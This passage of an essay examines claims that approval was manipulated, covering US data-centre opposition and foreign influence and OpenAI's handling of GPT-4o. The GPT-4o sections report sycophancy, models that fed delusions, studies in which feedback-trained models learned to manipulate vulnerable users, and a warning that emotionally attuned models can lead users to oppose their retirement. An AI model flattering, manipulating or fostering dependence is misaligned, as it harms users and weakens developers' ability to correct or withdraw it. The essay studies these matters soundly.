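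The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters, so each percentage point in Heatmap's poll represents about 1.7 million people. Opposition rose by 33 points. For 200 accounts to have produced just one of those points, each would have had to turn about 8,500 voters against data centres. Foreign influence of all kinds would have had to turn at least 21 of every 100 voters to create the majority against data centres that Heatmap found in May. There may be more accounts that nobody has found, but to have had that effect they would have to be very numerous and far more persuasive than the ones OpenAI caught.

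Alethea, a company that sells research on online threats, found pro-Russian accounts, Chinese state media and Iranian media spreading criticism of American data centres in the first half of 2026. The *New York Times* built an article around Alethea's analysis in July. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, accepts that the posts are real but says very little of what Alethea collected was false. Pro-Russian accounts had reposted thermal images that the American broadcaster PBS had aired. Chinese outlets had repeated reporting by Reuters and the *New York Times* on electricity costs, often for readers outside the United States.

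An American who sees the PBS images on a pro-Russian account learns what PBS viewers learned. True stories can still mislead if someone has picked only the unfavourable ones, but the critic then has to show that people saw enough of them to get a one-sided picture. Alethea does not claim this. It told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", and that to suggest otherwise would be dishonest. Yet it had already warned that such activity, if left unchecked, could lead to stalled permits and radicalised opposition.

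Headline writers have been less careful. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) attributes to OpenAI the claim that the accounts had an effect, but OpenAI had said it did not find one. Walker's headline also has China "fueling" the anger, although her article calls the organic opposition "very real". Someone who read only the headlines would think the accounts had been shown to increase opposition.

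### A petition in Maryland

The claims about activist groups deserve more attention because there is some evidence of an effect. In June 2025 Taylor Frazier McCollum started a petition against a $5 billion data centre on the site of a disused shopping mall in Landover, Maryland. Three months later, when it had 180 signatures, the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American Marxist-Leninist party, posted a video promoting it. The petition eventually passed 20,000 signatures. In July 2026 the county paused some data centre applications for two years. This account comes from RedState's *China-Linked Marxist Group Helps Put $5 Billion Maryland Data Center on Ice* (2026), which relies largely on reporting by the *Washington Free Beacon*. Both outlets are conservative. According to both, the party shares money and staff with organisations in the network of Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy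 technology entrepreneur who lives in China and sympathises with its government.

McCollum said the video helped her petition reach more people, so the party's help probably mattered. The evidence of a link to Beijing is much weaker. Shared funding with Singham's network would not show that the Chinese government requested or paid for the campaign, and RedState concedes that much of the party's funding is opaque. McCollum said she had received no money from outside groups connected to China.

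Even if Beijing had paid for the video, it would not follow that the people who signed were manipulated. The party did not hide its part in the campaign, and protesters carried signs with its logo. Signatures could have jumped because the video changed people's minds, or because it told people who already disliked the idea about the petition. The second explanation seems more likely. A Heatmap poll from just before the video's release found that 42 per cent of voters nationally opposed having a data centre near them. If opinion was similar in Prince George's County, which has about 950,000 residents, many times more than 20,000 people could have been willing to sign.

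Helping existing opponents to organise can still make opposition look more widespread than it is. A council that sees a crowd at every meeting may think the whole county agrees with the crowd, so O'Leary and Burgum would have a fair point if most residents were indifferent. The national polls make that less likely, but they don't measure opinion in Landover, which a local poll could do.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, counted 21 campaigns in 14 states that involved the party, and said they had helped to stall or block $23.6 billion of investment. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents delayed or blocked in the first three months of 2026. The two counts may use different methods. But even if the party deserved all the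 credit for its 21 campaigns, its total would be less than a fifth of what opponents held up in that one quarter.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviews most of these claims and reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks such groups have blocked data centres in one or two places, with the help of many angry residents, but that ordinary local opposition has been far greater than their efforts. He describes himself as pro-market and has little sympathy for the politics he thinks are behind the backlash, so he isn't defending his own side.

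### Why opinion may have changed without China

The timing of the shift makes it harder to blame the operations found so far. Change Research (2026) found that voters' opposition to building data centres across the United States rose from 14 per cent in March 2025 to 42 per cent that December, and then to 53 per cent in April 2026. The accounts that OpenAI banned were producing their material in the winter of 2025–26, when 28 of the 39 points of that increase had already happened.

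Electricity prices are one likely cause of the opposition. Meyer (2026), in *The Backlash to the Boom*, reports that the share of Americans who think data centres have helped drive up power prices rose from 28 to 53 per cent between August 2025 and May 2026. Power prices were also the Chinese accounts' theme, so a determined critic could see their influence in this rise. But when Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, only about one in five mentioned bills or other economic costs. Others mentioned water, energy use, pollution, noise or traffic. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) also suggests that many people care most about how a data centre would affect life in their community. People don't always know what changed their minds, but one would not expect a campaign about power bills to produce such varied objections.

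Direct experience can't explain much of the change either. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8 per cent of opponents in the Milltown survey knew of a data centre near their home. (Fortune claims that only 8 per cent live near one, but people can easily overlook a windowless building.) Opponents who have never seen a data centre probably got the idea from somebody else, but that is true of most political opinions. Few people who oppose a nuclear power plant have lived beside one, for example, so the opponents' lack of direct experience is little reason to suspect China.

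Many opponents may be judging AI itself. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomised survey experiment comparing attitudes to data centres with attitudes to warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), they conclude that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but treat a proposed data centre as a question about the whole AI industry. This could explain why data centres are unpopular, but it explains less well why opposition has grown. The Annenberg researchers found that local opposition rose by 12 points in four months while the other views they measured hardly changed. Perhaps people who already distrusted AI only recently began to connect it with data centres that might be built near them.

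Politicians helped them make that connection. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction nationwide, and Steve Bannon attacked AI from the right. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) shows that support has fallen most among Democrats since January, as it might if voters were listening to their own party's leaders. Public First also says the opposition is currently unique to America. Either a Chinese campaign aimed at Americans or a dispute among American politicians over domestic building projects would produce that pattern.

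*Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) reports that most Americans had hardly thought about data centres in December 2025. New opinions change easily, so it isn't very surprising that these changed a lot once bills, news reports and politicians all pushed them in the same direction. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. Linvill says he can't rule out that China quietly pays some influencers, but he sees no need for it to, because the people talking about data centres are real people with real opinions.

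### The industry's own campaign

Opponents of data centres can make the same charge against the supporters, and can point to a real campaign. In 2026, advertisements praising data centres spread across streaming television and social media under names such as Texas Connects and Connected Georgia. Heatmap reports that most of the videos seemed to be AI-generated but were not labelled as such. One aimed at Texans had more than 12 million views on YouTube. The campaign's websites gave no contact details, and a firm that serves clients who want to stay anonymous had registered their domains.

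Heatmap traced the campaigns to a single nonprofit, America Connects, which the industry's main trade group had set up. On its website, the trade group called the state campaigns "regional coalitions" that it partnered with. Josh Levi, the trade group's head, confirmed to Heatmap that they all belonged to the one nonprofit. He said the industry had to take part in the debate because "silence breeds mistrust", and that the money came from developers, suppliers and "workforce voices". He would not say how much they were spending.

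This is objectionable under a process test. A Texan who watches an advertisement from Texas Connects may well think a group of Texans made it, and would probably trust it less if he knew it came from the companies that want to build. The Chinese accounts were worse in one respect, because they invented people. A reader who sees ten fake Americans complaining about their bills may think ten more of his fellow citizens agree with him, whereas an advertisement from a front group is still recognisably an advertisement. But the industry's campaign was far larger. Its videos had millions of views, while almost nobody read the Chinese posts, so anyone alarmed by the posts should be at least as concerned about the videos.

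The polls offer little support for critics who say the advertisements manufactured approval of data centres, because little approval remains. In Heatmap's surveys, it fell by about half between August 2025 and May 2026, while the industry was expanding the campaign. The advertisements may have slowed the fall, but nobody has shown that they did. As with the Chinese accounts, view counts are not evidence that the advertisements changed minds.

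Critics should also consider supporters' reasons. In Gallup's survey, 55 per cent of supporters mentioned jobs. The advertisements promise jobs too, but some people know about the jobs at first hand. An electricians' union official in the Washington area says his members worked 28 million hours last year, twice as many as a decade earlier. An electrician who speaks for a data centre at a public hearing has an obvious interest in it, just as a homeowner worried about her bills has an interest in stopping it. Having an interest does not show that anyone misled either of them.

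A critic who says that the industry bought its remaining support has shown no more than Burgum did. Each can point to a real operation that hid who was behind it, but neither has shown that the operation changed many minds. Burgum's claim is less excusable because it dismisses the views of about 70 per cent of the public because of posts that hardly anyone saw. Still, opponents who object to O'Leary's methods should not use the same methods to dismiss an electrician who supports data centres.

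### Asking the voters

Either side could also find out whether people keep their opinion once they know who has been trying to influence it. The elections of November 2026, held five months after OpenAI's report, came close to testing this. *Technology Injunctions*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and that all but one of the results favoured restrictions. Sunnucks's *Advantage China?* reports that 76 per cent of voters in exit polls said they opposed a data centre in their community. The test was imperfect, because many voters had probably never heard about the Chinese accounts, and opponents are most likely to get a measure on the ballot where they are already strong. Still, months of publicity about foreign interference did not noticeably reduce the opposition.

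Box Elder County could have been a better test, since O'Leary had made his accusation there in public and then withdrawn it. He has cut the area meant for data centres to about a quarter of the original plan, and anger over Stratos helped unseat the president of the Utah Senate in a Republican primary in June. But in September, according to Banta's newspaper, people were still fighting over whether the county's voters would get a say on the project.

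## OpenAI, GPT-4o and user approval that the developer did not trust

Users of an AI model get no vote on how its developer changes it or when it will disappear, whereas opponents of a data centre can sometimes force a vote on it. Users do constantly show the developer what they like by rating answers, choosing between models and coming back. OpenAI more than once went against what many users of GPT-4o wanted, though it was the default model in ChatGPT for over a year. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model that users had liked in tests. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. The April update was the only one of these cases in which the company said that users' approval had misled it.

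### An update that users liked

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers with "reward signals", and making high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked good alone, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, which is an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users in ways that win their approval.

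Before the launch, OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the good ratings over the testers' hunch and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had changed its mind about the launch. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

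When OpenAI changed its mind, it was considering users' feedback after the launch as well as experts' advice, so it did not simply overrule its users. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating one answer, and he can enjoy hearing once that his idea is brilliant without wanting to hear it every day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

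OpenAI had reasonable grounds under a process test to discount users' approval, since it knew that its own training had rewarded answers for pleasing people. The remedy was also mild, because users got back the version from the week before and so lost little if the company was wrong. OpenAI also said that in future it would block a launch based on its testers' impressions even when users' ratings were good. That is sensible for a product with 500 million weekly users, but outsiders can't see when the company uses this power, or whether a tester has noticed flattery or merely dislikes a friendly tone.

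### Removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) pointed out that there was no notice period. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that users would no longer have to pick a model for each task (*ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that the removal had nothing to do with cost and that users had consistently asked for the choice to be made for them (Windows Central, *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*). A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did mention the expense of running a model, but he was talking about GPT-4.5.

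OpenAI defended removing the choice of models by citing users who did not want to choose. Other users objected at once, and the next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. OpenAI had already withdrawn the sycophantic April version, so that was not the version users got back.

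Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman also wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. He said that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology. He added that OpenAI would treat adults like adults, which would sometimes include pushing back to ensure they were getting what they really wanted. Berlin would have been wary of that last phrase, though pushing back in a conversation still leaves the decision with the user.

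OpenAI's stated reason for removing GPT-4o, simplicity, fits the facts at least as well as distrust of users' attachment to it. OpenAI removed seven other models on the same day, including several that people valued mainly for reasoning or coding. Within days it returned GPT-4o to anyone who paid $20 a month, which would be odd if it thought the attachment was the problem. According to Search Engine Journal, it also planned to make GPT-5 warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", which sounds more like a judgement about taste than about harm. There is some evidence of distrust, however. Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that the company also listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements.

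Some commentators were readier to discount the users' approval. Daring Fireball expressed surprise that so many people had been "fooled" by GPT-4o's flattery, and said of those mourning a companion that "These people need help". But it was sympathetic to a subscriber who had used different models for different tasks and lost them all overnight. In both cases the only evidence was the user's own account of why the model mattered, so Daring Fireball was applying a content test. Some of the mourners may well have needed help, but that doesn't show they were wrong about what they had lost.

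In September OpenAI did something more clearly paternalistic. Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had selected. There is a good argument for doing this when someone is in crisis, if the other model handles such conversations better. But a user who had chosen GPT-4o to talk about her feelings could lose it during those conversations.

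### Retirement for low use

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had asked for, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. The last reason concerns resources, though OpenAI did not say how much GPT-4o cost to run. Nor did it say in the announcement that attachment to the model was unhealthy.

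OpenAI may have had other motives. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had fed their relatives' delusions or encouraged them to kill themselves. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had posted in November that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and added "I hope it dies soon". The post is weak evidence of why the company acted, because it gives only one employee's opinion.

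The 0.1 per cent would represent several hundred thousand people if OpenAI was counting from anything like the 700 million who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025. Most users could not have chosen GPT-4o because they did not pay. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the option. GPT-4o was also no longer the default, and many people never change a default. OpenAI had made all the decisions that reduced the model's use before it cited low use as a reason to retire it. Even so, 2 per cent would be a small minority, so the company's main point holds.

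Altman's "plenty of notice" turned out to be 15 days. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Request for transparency + model choice after removal of GPT-4o*, that no notice had appeared in the app. GPT-4o remained available through the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were building their own versions. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the latest fixed version still on offer dates from November 2024.

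OpenAI could stop offering GPT-4o against the wishes of its remaining users without discounting their approval, just as a bakery can stop making a loaf that few people buy without claiming that those who love it are deluded. Liking a product gives people some claim to fair notice, but it does not normally oblige a company to keep supplying it. The charge of manipulation matters more when someone uses it to argue that these users had no real complaint.

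### What the protesters said

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it as a tool, and 6 per cent did both. One user said the model had saved them from anxiety and depression. Another called it a partner in a creative business and said its sudden removal had damaged that business. A third compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and says the child doesn't know what it wants.

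Posts with complaints about losing a choice were more likely to mention users' rights (28 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of other posts). The share was 52 per cent among posts that used words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Lai suggests that taking the choice away turned private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, though people who already think in terms of rights may simply be more likely to describe a product change as coercion.

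Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts. About 27,600 of them made a specific demand. In 46 per cent of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42 per cent they wanted GPT-4o kept or restored. In about 13 per cent, they objected to people who portrayed the users as addicted or deluded, or dismissed their posts as spam. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement.

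These numbers are rough. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts, and has so far checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing it with that of other models and one human on 200 posts. Both studies also cover people who chose to campaign, from 381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's, so neither can show what most of GPT-4o's users thought.

Still, the posts show that many protesters were asking for more than the return of a friend. Someone charmed into depending on a chatbot can still be right that a company should give notice and explain itself. Even if manipulation explained all of the affection for GPT-4o, that would not be a reason to ignore those demands.

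*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher with a harsher view of the protest, who warns that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its retirement. That would make their attachment a safety concern. This could happen, and a developer should worry about it, because fear of its customers could stop it from withdrawing a harmful product. But if the protest counts as a symptom of the model's influence, nothing users say can count against the argument, which was Polsby's complaint about false consciousness.

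### Ratings that reward harmful influence

The evidence that approval can reward harmful influence is stronger than the evidence that it did so among the #keep4o protesters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 AI models and human advisers responded to people describing something they had done. The models endorsed the person's actions about 50 per cent more often than the humans did, even when the person mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

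The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would make it more sycophantic.

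The experiments measured what people intended to do after a short exchange and did not follow them long enough to show whether friendships suffered. Some participants may also have been in the right, in which case an apology would have been a mistake. But the AI took people's side regardless of whether they deserved it, which is enough to make their approval of it unreliable.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, used an automated system to examine 1.5 million real conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the researchers were from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. About 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming that strangers were persecuting him. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and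 1 in 6,000 for actions. Severe risks were therefore rare, but at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would still have about 77,000 such conversations daily.

Users gave more favourable ratings to conversations with a higher risk of this kind. People may like being led astray in these ways. Alternatively, people who bring a personal crisis to an AI may be grateful for any help, so their conversations score well for reasons unrelated to distortion. The study can't fully separate these explanations. It covers one company's users, and it mostly measures a potential for harm that an AI detected in the text, because the researchers could not observe what happened to people after the conversation.

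When there were signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have acted on the AI's advice or judgements and regretted it gave below-average ratings, but those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Waiting for people's later verdict can therefore identify some harmful influence, such as when someone regrets sending a message. It can't identify the harm to a man who still believes that strangers are persecuting him, because he has no reason to complain.

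Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A test like OpenAI's in April, which measured users as a group, could easily miss such a model.

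### Which self should the system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out the underlying problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and here it stands for what a person wants. Most methods for making an AI system do what people want assume that this function is fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it change. At each step, the next state of the world and the person's next preferences both depend on the current state, her current preferences and the system's action. The system can therefore raise its score either by giving the person what she wants or by changing what she wants to something easier to provide.

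Suppose Nadia is writing a novel and a system can give her one of two assistants. One criticises her drafts frankly and leaves her preferences as they are. The other praises everything and keeps her company, and after six months she would come to prefer that. The table gives her scores out of ten.

| Option | Nadia today | Nadia after six months with the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Frank critic | 7 | 3 |
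| Flattering companion | 4 | 9 |
| No assistant | 5 | 5 |

If the system relies on Nadia's present preferences, it gives her the critic, which she prefers by 7 to 4. If it relies on her later preferences, it compares how she would score each one once she had it. She would still score the critic at 7 but would score the companion at 9, so the system gives her the companion, satisfying a preference that it created.

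The system might instead add up her satisfaction in each six-month period. The critic scores 7 every time, while the companion scores 4 in the first period and 9 in each later one. The critic leads 14 to 13 after a year, but the companion leads 22 to 21 after eighteen months. This is awkward for OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring over a longer period corrects for flattery that people soon tire of, but it also gives the system time to benefit from changing them.

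A more cautious rule allows only what both selves prefer to having no assistant. This rules out the companion, because Nadia scores it at 4 today and no assistant at 5. The critic passes if we count only the later self it would produce. But if we also count the later self the companion would have produced, she scores the critic at 3 and vetoes it, so the real Nadia gets no assistant. It seems odd to give a veto to someone who will never exist.

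The cautious rule also blocks changes for the better. Suppose Omar, a student, can choose between a machine that gives him answers and a tutor that makes him work. Today he scores the machine at 7 and the tutor at 4, but after six months with the tutor he would score the tutor at 9 and the machine at 3. Most people would say that the tutor had educated Omar and that the companion had spoiled Nadia. But their scores are identical, so a rule based only on the scores cannot approve one change and reject the other. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and find that each either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful.

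A process test can distinguish the two. The tutor changes Omar by teaching him things he can check, while the companion would praise Nadia's chapters whether or not they were good. She could apply a version of this test by asking whether the companion had ever disliked anything she wrote.

The protesters who loved GPT-4o were later selves in this sense, since the model had helped to shape what they wanted from a chatbot. The people who had moved to GPT-5.2 by January 2026 were later selves too, because they moved after months in which OpenAI had made newer models the default. If OpenAI may discount users' affection for GPT-4o because the model produced it, the company should be careful about citing the move to GPT-5.2 as proof of what users prefer.

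### Proposals and written rules

Two proposals from 2026 try to govern how AI changes people's preferences instead of assuming that it doesn't. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. It says that when an AI system influences a person's values, they should develop coherently and from good information, she should be able to endorse that development on reflection, and manipulation should be limited. The idea of layers helps with Omar, who may want ready-made answers tonight and also want to become a chemist. The tutor goes against the first wish but serves the second, and he had both before he started using it.

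The proposal is harder to apply to Nadia if she also wants company, a need at least as lasting as her wish to write well. Someone then has to decide which wish is deeper. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking people about their preferences helps to form them, so even a survey of what users endorse on reflection would influence the answer.

*Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), pays more attention to who decides. Its contributors, who include staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish, but they recognise that this could become paternalism if a developer builds its own idea of a good life into the system. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Under consented guidance, Omar could authorise the tutor to refuse him ready-made answers because he wants to learn, whereas it would be imposition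 if the developer decided that for him. People who just want a system that follows instructions could have one.

This is the more promising of the two proposals, because it gives the present self a say without forbidding change. Nadia could read an honest description of what the companion would do to her tastes and then accept or decline. But her consent would depend on the description, which the company selling the companion would normally write. And a user who started talking to GPT-4o in 2024 to plan meals had no reason to think she was consenting to a friendship.

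The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, says that they should not flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own. If a user's plan seems likely to defeat his broader goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect his decision. In October 2025, OpenAI added that the model should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

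Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has similar rules. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to maximise their engagement, but it also treats moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. Whether reliance on Claude is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a programmer may be happy never to learn how a piece of code works, but one who has said she wants to improve her skills may not be. This test is counterfactual, and Claude usually has to guess the answer from one conversation.

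The constitution also says that Anthropic does not treat Claude's endorsement of it as strong evidence that it is right, because Anthropic trains Claude on the document. Bernard Williams made the same point about subjects whose rulers have produced their acceptance. Users are in a much better position than Claude, because they have lives and opinions that no AI company gave them. But a developer that discounts its model's approval on these grounds has some reason to discount its customers' approval too, though by less, even when they are pleased with the company.

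Both documents set out how a model should treat the person it is talking to, but neither gives users a procedure for challenging the company when it changes or withdraws the model. OpenAI made the decision about GPT-4o itself, even though its models may have to respect a user's final decision about her novel.

### When the developer is also the judge

An AI developer trains the model that influences users, holds the records of how they responded, and decides whether the model helped or flattered them. By contrast, the judges who annulled Romania's election had not run Georgescu's campaign, and Gaventa did not own the valley he studied. The developer may reach the right answer, as OpenAI probably did in April 2025, but users have to trust that it did.

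Users can appeal to the company's promises, but vague ones such as "plenty of notice" are worth little. In its first statement on sycophancy, OpenAI also said it was exploring ways to bring broader "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. Its later announcements about GPT-4o cite feedback and usage figures but mention no vote or panel of users that could have bound the company.

Users can also leave, which is a check on a company that wants their money. This check is weaker for users who see their companion as inseparable from one model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote a user quoted by Lai. Nearly a thousand of Wu's posts asked for ways to preserve old models or run them independently, for example by publishing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That would protect users' choice from the developer's judgement, but it would also stop the developer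 from withdrawing a model that turned out to be dangerous.

Courts can hear from families who say that GPT-4o harmed someone, but a user who says that it helped her and that she misses it probably has no case to bring, so courts would mostly hear about one of the two possible errors. Outside researchers could consider both, but they can't study large numbers of private conversations unless a company lets them. The Claude study is credible partly because its findings were unflattering to the company that supplied the data, but a company can stop this kind of research if it dislikes the findings.

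Asking users again would be fairer than leaving the whole judgement to the developer. Before retiring a model on the grounds that it manipulates people, a company could show users the evidence, let them use both that model and an alternative for some months, and then ask which they wanted. An outside body could hold the data and publish the result. OpenAI accidentally ran something like this between August 2025 and February 2026, when its paying customers could use both GPT-4o and its successors. Most people used the successors. The trial was imperfect, because ChatGPT could switch models during emotional conversations and nobody had shown users evidence about how GPT-4o might have affected them.

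Some people kept choosing GPT-4o throughout those six months. If they had also seen the evidence and still wanted it, OpenAI could have retired the model for lack of use anyway, but it would have been much harder to say they had only been flattered into liking it.

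## What the cases share and where they differ

Few people who say that approval was manipulated have as much control over the situation as OpenAI had over GPT-4o. The table compares the seven cases, with the Romanian and French courts on separate rows because their decisions were so different.

| Case | Test | Judge | Judge's stake | Evidence of effect | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
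| Constituent Assembly, 1918 | Process for the outdated lists; content for the superiority of soviets | Bolshevik leaders | Their hold on power | Some for the lists; little that voters were deceived | Dissolution without a new election | None |
| Clear Fork Valley | Counterfactual: how people acted when control weakened | A scholar | His thesis and his work with activists | Good for fear, weak for false belief | Publication, and help with complaints | Criticism from scholars and residents |
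| Consciousness-raising | Process and counterfactual: talking without bosses or husbands | The members | Their own jobs and marriages | Shared stories; later surveys on harassment | A public complaint | Open argument, including with other women |
| Experiments with AI | Counterfactual: random assignment | Researchers | Credit for a striking result | Measured, and mostly gone within months | None | Replication |
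| Romania, 2024 | Process: money, labels and promotion | Constitutional Court | No direct stake, though politicians appoint the judges | A late surge; no estimate of its cause | New election, from which officials barred the first-round winner | None in Romania |
| Montargis, 2026 | Process: a defamatory video with no time to reply | Administrative tribunal | None apparent | A margin of 59 votes | New election, open to the winner | Conseil d'État |
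| Data centres | Process: alleged Chinese influence | Investors and officials | Money or policy | Real operations, but no sign of much effect on opinion | Disregarding opponents | Defamation suits; local votes |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Process: training that rewarded pleasing answers | OpenAI | Customers and reputation | Reports of flattery from users and testers | Return to the previous version | None that binds the company |

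Most of the people who acted on a claim of manipulation had not measured its effect, and the people who did measure an effect had no power to act on it. Researchers can say fairly precisely how far a conversation with AI moves the average participant, but Romania's judges cancelled a national election without estimating how many votes the unlawful promotion had won. Some of this gap is unavoidable because an experiment takes months and a court may have two days, so anyone who wants a decision based on measurement has to arrange the measurement before the dispute begins.

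The size of the judge's stake explains the severity of the remedy less well than one might expect. OpenAI had a lot to lose in April 2025 and still chose a mild remedy, whereas the Romanian judges had little to gain personally and cancelled votes that people were already casting. The cases differ more in what people could do afterwards if the judge was wrong. Voters in Montargis may elect the same man again. The peasants who had voted for the Socialist Revolutionaries got no second election. Georgescu's supporters did get one, but he was not on the ballot.

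### Where the tests disagree

A content test is the easiest to apply, because it requires no evidence about money, letters or algorithms. It also makes asking people again pointless. If wanting the detention law is the sign of defective judgement, a voter who reads an honest account of the law and still wants it has only shown the defect again. So one way to find out which test a critic is really using is to ask whether he would accept the result of a second vote.

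Process and counterfactual tests leave room for a second answer, but they can disagree about the same person. Suppose Anna has wanted longer detention for years, and then gets a letter that misleads her about crime. Her approval fails a process test but passes a counterfactual one, because she would have approved without the letter. Ben opposed the law until he read an accurate and fair letter, so his results are the reverse. A critic has no good reason to discount either person's approval, since his complaint holds only against people who changed their minds because something misled them. He can't identify those people from polls taken before and after the campaign.

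### Consent shaped by injustice

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that liberals need a theory of false consciousness too. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), he criticises John Stuart Mill for opposing state action against Mormon polygamy on the grounds that it was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned". On this reading, Mill treated the women's consent as decisive without asking how they had come to give it, though he may have meant something subtler.

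Enoch's main example is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, in a community where this is common. She wants to do this, and may do so without anyone threatening or deceiving her. But her preference comes from a social order that wrongs her, so Enoch thinks that when she acts on it, she is not living by commitments that are truly her own. He calls the value she lacks nonalienation and distinguishes it from sovereignty, which is having the last word. She still has sovereignty if nobody stops her.

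Enoch rejects tests that judge a preference by its content. If another woman went hungry for her husband out of love, in a place where nobody expected it, the choice could be fully her own. And if someone used unjust means to give a person better preferences, those preferences would not be her own either, however admirable they were. He is also sceptical of process tests that avoid moral judgement. Deeply oppressed people have not always been coerced or manipulated, and he doubts that anyone can define either term in morally neutral language.

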